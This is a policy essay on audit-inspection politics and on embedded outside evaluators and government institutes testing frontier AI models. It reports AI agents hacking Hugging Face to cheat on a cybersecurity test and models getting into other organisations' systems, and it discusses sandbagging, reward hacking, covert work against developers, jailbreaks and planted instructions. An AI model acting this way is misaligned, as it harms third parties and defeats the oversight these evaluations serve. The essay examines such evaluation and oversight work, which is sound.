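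Logothetis wants inspections to focus on each firm's system of quality control, with reviews of individual audits serving mainly to check how the system works. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* quotes his reasoning: "Audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements." He has also said that the PCAOB may inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). There is a good argument for focusing on systems, since a bad one can spoil hundreds of audits that nobody inspects. But inspectors would rely more on the firms' own assessments of where the risks lie. Staff also don't always follow sound procedures, as happened at BRE, the laboratory that tested Grenfell's insulation.

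An outside check on those assessments may also disappear. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports a proposal to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. The SEC approved amendments to the quality-control rule on 2 November 2026 (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). Cohn reported in August that the PCAOB had also decided to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

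The SEC is building its own team to investigate auditors, which could improve enforcement. The PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant complained that firms drag them out for that reason, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). The new team would also move some of the PCAOB's work to an agency closer to the president.

### Better audits or softer inspections?

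These changes make the 2025 results hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) examines the fall in the Big Four's combined rate from 20% to 8%. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The article calculates that the chance of so large a fall through random variation alone was about 1 in 14,000.

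The article suggests that the firms may have persuaded the new board or the SEC to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed, though it describes this theory as speculative. A firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to object, and it can later ask the SEC to review the result. In 2025 all four reports carried the same date, but in 2026 their dates were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but published none for this much larger one.

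Real improvement is also plausible. The rates had been falling for two years, and EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton improved too, though proportionally less. The inspections took place in 2025, before the new members arrived, and preliminary findings that year had already pointed to better results. A more lenient board could still have changed the final reports.

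The public cannot settle the question because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret. The PCAOB would gain credibility if Congress let it publish how many findings it had dropped after a firm objected, without naming the clients. Honest firms would benefit too. If EY's audits really did improve so much, EY now gets less credit than it deserves because of doubts about the board.

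### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The president's control over the SEC became firmer on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Six of the nine justices held that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld it.

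The ruling concerned the FTC, but its reasoning covers officials who exercise executive power, for example by making binding rules, investigating companies and suing them. The SEC does all three. A president could therefore probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will, and the commissioners can dismiss the PCAOB's members. Neither group would then have legal protection from dismissal.

Under the ruling, an agency that exercises no executive power may still be able to protect its leaders, and the court did not decide whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. A body that only measures and publishes, with no power to make rules or punish, would have a better claim to protection than the PCAOB, but the court did not define where executive power ends. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, observed that the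 majority also made no exception for the civil service rules that protect ordinary federal staff.

### Accountability and insulation

The case for political control starts from the PCAOB's power. Its unelected members write rules for a whole profession, and companies must pay for their work through what Atkins calls a tax. If the president cannot remove such officials, voters have nobody to blame for their failures. The Supreme Court added that officials free from the president often become more obedient to Congress, which the audit profession can also lobby. Secure tenure would also have made it harder for the SEC to replace the PCAOB's leadership after the KPMG leaks.

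Supporters of insulating the board from political control argue that it needs expertise and continuity. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would upset agencies, including the SEC, that Congress had designed to make technical decisions without partisanship. An inspector's finding should depend on the audit file, which does not change after an election. Audit firms and their clients have more at stake in PCAOB appointments than most voters do, so control by elected politicians can become control by the industry. A firm that expects a friendlier board in two years also has good reason to delay a case.

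The accountability argument is stronger for the board's rules, budget and priorities than for its individual findings. Elected politicians can reasonably decide how much to spend on inspections or how strict a standard should be, but they have no good reason to influence the board's judgment of whether a particular auditor had enough evidence. Logothetis himself has complained that the PCAOB "has been politicized", in CFO Brew's *The PCAOB should not be a black box, chair says*.

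After *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer rely on tenure to separate the two. It could still fix the levy for several years at a time and require the SEC to publish its reasons whenever it overrules an inspection finding. The law already requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection of a public company's auditor, and a new chair cannot waive that requirement.

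## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Unlike the PCAOB, which Congress empowered to demand audit firms' working papers, the private organisations that evaluate AI models see only what a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) agrees to show them. Until 2026 this was usually a nearly finished model. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements under which staff from four outside organisations, known in the industry as embedded evaluators, will examine parts of its training and internal work.

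### From finished models to training runs

OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. Some organisations run their own tests on an early version of a model, for example to see whether it could help with a cyberattack. Others review tests that OpenAI has run. OpenAI also invites experts to try tasks from their field, such as biology, and judge how much the model would help a novice.

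These testers often saw more than an ordinary customer would. OpenAI gave some of them versions of its models without safety restrictions and let some read the model's chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. That text can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming because it has noticed a test. But many evaluations took place shortly before release, on the final checkpoint, the last copy of the model saved during training.

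Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, thinks this is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

1. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A model working against its developers might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.
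2. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. A tester who has only the model cannot examine these.
3. A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That seems right, although an embedded evaluator would have caught it only by looking at the right experiment at the right time. Apollo also has an interest in the argument, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator.

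Access to training would also help evaluators detect slower changes. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, models could increasingly favour what their grader would reward over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for. An evaluator needs several checkpoints from training to see such a trend, so an outsider who receives only the last one would miss it.

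Some tests are also too expensive for an outsider to repeat. In 2025 OpenAI tested how dangerous its publicly downloadable gpt-oss models might become if someone retrained them to do harm. It did the retraining itself and asked outside organisations to review its methods, because few of them had the infrastructure to retrain the models. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, but the review was not a back-check because nobody outside OpenAI repeated the work.

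### The FrontierMath dispute

An earlier dispute concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research nonprofit Epoch AI released in November 2024. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that developers could not train their models on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it had not known about the funding.

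OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems for checking. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

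Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured a score of about 10%, but the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI may also have used more computing power and a different selection of problems in that test. The dispute damaged Epoch's independence in appearance, whether or not it was independent in fact. If Epoch had been able to announce the funding and the access at the start, readers could have given less weight to OpenAI's December score.

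### Contracts that testers could not describe

OpenAI's contracts with its other testers contained similar restrictions. According to excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, testers needed its written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts also list the contract's terms as confidential, so a tester could not freely tell readers how much control OpenAI had over the report. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the clauses, which let outsiders see the problem.

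In June 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed in a "note on independence" at the top that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Readers therefore know that OpenAI could have changed the post, but not whether it did.

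A pilot that summer gave evaluators more access but less freedom to describe their work. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to review the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found flaws and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted material. They said they expected more transparency in future.

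An evaluator's right to disclose that its report was redacted matters even if it cannot reveal what was removed, because readers otherwise cannot tell a complete report from a censored one. If evaluators can announce each redaction and explain how it affects their conclusions, the developer loses some trust with every redaction and so has a reason to request only those it needs. Disclosing a redaction rarely reveals a trade secret, so this should be one of the easier terms for a developer to accept.

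### A pledge and three dismissals

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would also have them and would give them "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it needs a deadline, or the developer could keep an embarrassing finding private by delaying the fix.

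On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said nobody told him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

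Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and denied having done so, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang did not link her dismissal to a particular conversation with evaluators, but she wrote that her former colleagues would learn from the firings that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

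OpenAI replied on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its statement, which describes "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. It agreed with their call to preserve monitoring of models' reasoning and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It gave no details of the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

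Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR could still have told it something that OpenAI had not authorised. According to Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Without details, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether they did, or whether OpenAI would have fired another employee for the same thing. Balesni has invited OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns in writing. If the three agreed, OpenAI could also let an outside lawyer read its investigation and publish a conclusion.

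The dismissals may affect evaluators even if OpenAI was right to make them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. He has an obvious grievance, and OpenAI disputes his account of his dismissal. But an employee who is unsure which conversations are safe will probably avoid evaluators. Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and the next month it announced METR as one of four assessors.

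### The November agreements

OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The four assessors have different tasks, mostly concerning alignment, or how far a model follows the intentions of its developers and users.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring as well. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

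Several accounts add details of the terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's statements at length. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarises a TechCrunch report on Apollo's access, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares all four assessors. A dash in the table marks a term that remains unclear. The contract may still include that term, because OpenAI also has general protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

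| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| Payment | – | METR accepts none for risk assessments | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | – |
| OpenAI approves the assessor's staff | – | – | Yes | – |
| Access | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to four agreed claims | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
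| Employee interviews | Employees authorised by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | – | Researchers approved by OpenAI | – |
| Redaction rights | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | – | OpenAI may request cuts of intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
| Limits on publication | Information from employees needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | – | Nothing on internal-only models | Work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
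| Disputes | – | – | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee | – |

The longer visits are an improvement. Apollo's six people will have 24 person-months. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had six days on site, or at most 18 researcher-days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

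Unlike the other groups OpenAI lists as assessors, Goodfire produces work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Outside help with debugging may make models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to independent assessment. OpenAI's list of assessors would have been more accurate without Goodfire.

### Transluce's terms in detail

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of how one of these agreements works. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the tests the company uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce will judge whether these tests are good enough, not certify that a model is safe.

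OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company needs a check like this before showing outsiders its unreleased models. But OpenAI could also use it to exclude a well-informed critic on vague grounds, so it would help if Transluce reported any rejections.

The team will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their chains of thought. It can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce can use some of its own tools. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

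Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, which will supply devices, workspace and computing power. This removes the usual fee, but OpenAI still controls resources that Transluce needs. The two organizations also intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. The first visit lasts six weeks, from early December to mid-January, so Transluce may be negotiating its next visit while it writes up the first. DeAngelo described the same pressure on auditors who hope to keep a client for later years.

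Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can read it before release and request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests fail to detect when an unreleased model lies to its users, it could not publish that result. If a released model had the same problem, Transluce could report it for that model but might have to omit some evidence. Evaluators had asked to work inside companies partly because unreleased models may be dangerous, so this restriction removes much of what outsiders could have learned from the pilot.

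Transluce will give its full, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. Enron's audit committee got no such report from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. But the Safety and Security Committee is part of OpenAI, and the public must trust it to act on what it reads.

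Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from an industry group chaired by Transluce's head of governance.

### When an employee talks to an evaluator

Some Boeing employees knew about the dangers of MCAS before the first crash, but the FAA did not hear about those dangers. Interviewing employees could help an embedded evaluator learn about the dangers they know of. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows such interviews within limits.

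OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If someone OpenAI has not chosen approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

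An engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could check the monitoring records and publish the finding if they showed the gap. Without access to those records, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. Requiring confirmation is a fair safeguard against gossip and honest mistakes, but it is less suitable for a claim that OpenAI has reason to deny.

The rule about unlisted employees is harder to defend, especially so soon after the dismissals. An engineer who wants to report a problem that her manager has ignored must expect OpenAI to find out that she contacted Apollo. OpenAI could let evaluators hear such concerns in confidence and require attestation only before publication. That would protect its secrets almost as well, because Apollo's staff must already keep what they learn confidential.

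### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access in its own pilot "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Apollo Research likewise describes its access rules as "scoped". Under the terms UA.News describes, OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

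METR had asked for more in an October proposal, where it said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the November assessment would be "less expansive". But METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, which a tester hired to check one claim could not do.

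Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones adds that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what its assessors investigate or set different terms for each.

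OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Security is a stronger reason for limits on evaluators than the lack of standards. Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and the same evaluator may work with competing developers. METR, for example, has assessed models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The fear is reasonable, since a former inspector took confidential PCAOB files to KPMG. This risk justifies on-site devices, escorts and staff screening, but it does not by itself justify limiting which safety questions an evaluator may ask. Full access to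 Slack would expose private messages and unrelated business, so as a compromise, developers could let evaluators search it for agreed topics.

The lack of standards explains a cautious start, but standards were also lacking in September, when Altman made his promise. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI now says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, which is a much easier promise to keep than Altman's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge in its announcement and suspects the company is retreating from it. He also welcomes the programme, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. The access Transluce receives in 2027 will be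 a good test of whether the November terms were a first step towards fulfilling Altman's pledge or a substitute for it.

### What Anthropic and the other developers have agreed

Anthropic promised its evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and speaking with staff. It chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during tests.

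Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The signatories may compete with Accenture for this work, but Andersen's consulting for Enron, which it also audited, supports their argument.

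DeAngelo's argument implies that Accenture's size could help keep it independent, since it earns roughly $70 billion a year and has many other clients to lose, though size did not keep Andersen honest. Anthropic and Accenture could reduce the risk to independence by keeping Faculty's evaluators, and the people who decide their pay and promotion, separate from the joint business group.

The other large developers have made vaguer commitments. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (previously xAI) signed the White House Accord, promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. That promise does not specify whether the evaluator would work inside the company or see a model during training. xAI has given METR access to models, but this is closer to the older kind of testing.

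### Dependence without a fee

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. METR does accept free model access and tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for model use, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline and that payment never depends on the result.

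Turning down a company's fee helps, but an evaluator can still depend heavily on the company and lose something by publishing a harsh report. In the inequality for auditors, V was the future profit from a client, but for a nonprofit evaluator it is mostly access to models. An evaluator without access to the next model has less to publish, gives donors fewer reasons to support it and has less to offer the researchers it wants to hire.

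An evaluator that takes no fees needs another source of money. In October 2024 METR announced about $17 million in funding through the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropists together to fund large projects. That is a large sum for a nonprofit but very small by the standards of the AI industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model.

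Donors can also have a stake in an evaluator's findings. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is both an early investor in Anthropic and a major donor to AI safety research. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer a reassuring report, while one who thinks AI could destroy humanity might prefer an alarming one. An evaluator is less exposed to these pressures if it has several donors with different views and publishes their names.

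Owning shares creates a similar problem for individual evaluators. Evaluation organizations sometimes hire people from AI companies, and a former employee may still own shares that would lose value after a bad report. Financial auditors are not allowed to own shares in their clients, and the same rule would make sense for AI evaluators. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

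People also move from testing bodies to AI companies. Among the researchers OpenAI dismissed, Balesni had worked at Apollo and Korbak at the British government's AI Security Institute. Their experience probably made them better at working with evaluators. But evaluators who may want a job at OpenAI have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and OpenAI can usually pay them more than a nonprofit can.

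A developer can even try to buy the evaluator. The Information reported, according to Mowshowitz, that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, nearly 300 times METR's grant, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, or at least expects to do better without OpenAI. Even so, its founders and investors now know roughly what a good relationship with OpenAI might be worth. Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce have an advantage here because they have no shareholders who could profit from a sale.

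Computing power affects what evaluators can find as well as what they might hesitate to publish. Suppose a model sabotages its task in one run out of 10,000. An evaluator with enough computing power for 1,000 independent runs has a

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

chance of seeing this at least once. With 30,000 runs the chance is about 95%. A developer could therefore make a rare problem hard to find by being stingy with computing power, without withholding any document or redacting a word. Evaluators should publish how many runs they could afford and how rare a behaviour those runs could have detected.

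METR has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Both Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so METR did not need permission to run its tests or publish the results. But it could not see how the companies had trained the models or were using them internally, which would have required their consent.

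## Government AI testing institutes and political pressure

Private evaluators such as METR and Transluce rely on AI companies for access and on donors or clients for money. Taxes fund government institutes, so they don't depend on fees. The two best-known are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. Both test advanced models before release, but neither can force a developer to provide one. In 2026 the White House forced out a CAISI director and stopped the center from publishing most of its work.

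### Money, staff and legal powers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the US Commerce Department. AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both therefore answer to politicians, and no law gives either director a fixed term.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated that AISI's budget was nearly six times CAISI's, and reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff. In October, the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

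Developers give both institutes access voluntarily. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers may give the US government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. A bill introduced in November would make reviews compulsory but give the models to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that publishes much less than NIST.

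### What the new names changed

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security, including weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and would not address bias or free speech. The institute continued to test for dangerous capabilities.

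The American change went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. It became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* after Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the NIST page of that name, the center is to be industry's main contact in government and to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It must also assess adversaries' models, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure US dominance of international standards.

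A body with that mandate promotes the industry it tests. The FAA had a similar double role until Congress removed the promotion of aviation from its mandate in 1996. The restriction to demonstrable risks is easier to defend because it discourages speculation, but a tester may need to look for a danger before anyone can demonstrate it.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with Communist Party talking points. On 30 September, CAISI published a report comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Like METR, CAISI could download DeepSeek's models without needing the company's permission.

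The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and the gap in security was larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's restrictions, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

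Critics objected that CAISI's evaluation was trade policy presented as science. The government had chosen to test a foreign competitor, and its commerce secretary then used the results to warn customers away. One set of tests measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, but there was no equivalent for American politics. CAISI did not claim to have found a hidden backdoor.

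CAISI's measurements can be accurate even if it chose to test DeepSeek for political reasons. Companies that build on DeepSeek's models need to know how easily an attacker can hijack them, and anyone who doubted CAISI's scores on the public benchmarks could download the same models and repeat the tests. This is a strong answer to the trade-policy objection where the benchmarks are public, but CAISI also used private ones. It has since assessed two more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, while revealing little about how it evaluates models, according to the NDTV article *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. By then the administration was exploring ways to restrict Chinese open models. CAISI could best answer the objection by publishing equally detailed results for American models, good and bad.

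### British findings about American models

AISI has reported unwelcome results about leading Western developers. In 2024 it and the American institute jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The British testers found that they could routinely get around the model's safeguards, and the two institutes published the result under their own names. Earlier that year AISI found five models highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks but did not name them, which made that report much less useful to customers.

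More recent findings have reached the public through the developers. Transformer reports that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. Developers write these cards themselves to describe a model's abilities and risks. This puts AISI in a very different position from CAISI in the DeepSeek case:

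| | CAISI on DeepSeek | AISI on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the subject | The White House, through its Action Plan | OpenAI, by submitting the model |
| Access | Public downloads | Whatever OpenAI agreed to give |
| Who controlled the published text | The US government | OpenAI, as author of the card |
| What the public received | A government report with scores | A developer's account of the flaws |

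OpenAI deserves credit for including the flaws, but readers cannot tell whether the card covers everything AISI found. A short statement from AISI confirming that it does would help. CAISI's absence from the cards doesn't prove that its testers found nothing, since they may have reported their findings privately.

### Political control of CAISI in 2026

In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he became CAISI's director. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising where Burns had worked. Someone who recently worked for a tested company has a conflict of interest, and a cooling-off period would have been a fair rule. But Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, remained CAISI's head of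 AI safety, so the objection seems to have been to Anthropic more than to former industry staff.

The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The center still had no permanent leader in November.

CAISI also lost control of what it published. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test new models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement disappeared from the government's website within a week. In June officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out Trump's executive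 order. CAISI kept testing internally, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how well a model can hack may help attackers. But this does not explain a general halt, since CAISI could have published scores without the details. The halt was also incomplete, as CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, after officials had given the order. Perhaps officials saw less need for secrecy about a model that anyone could download. Even so, a center that publishes assessments of Chinese models but not American ones will look like an arm of trade policy, however good its measurements are.

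The government has been just as secretive about its own rules. It finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November it refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

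In October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), an official attributes the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

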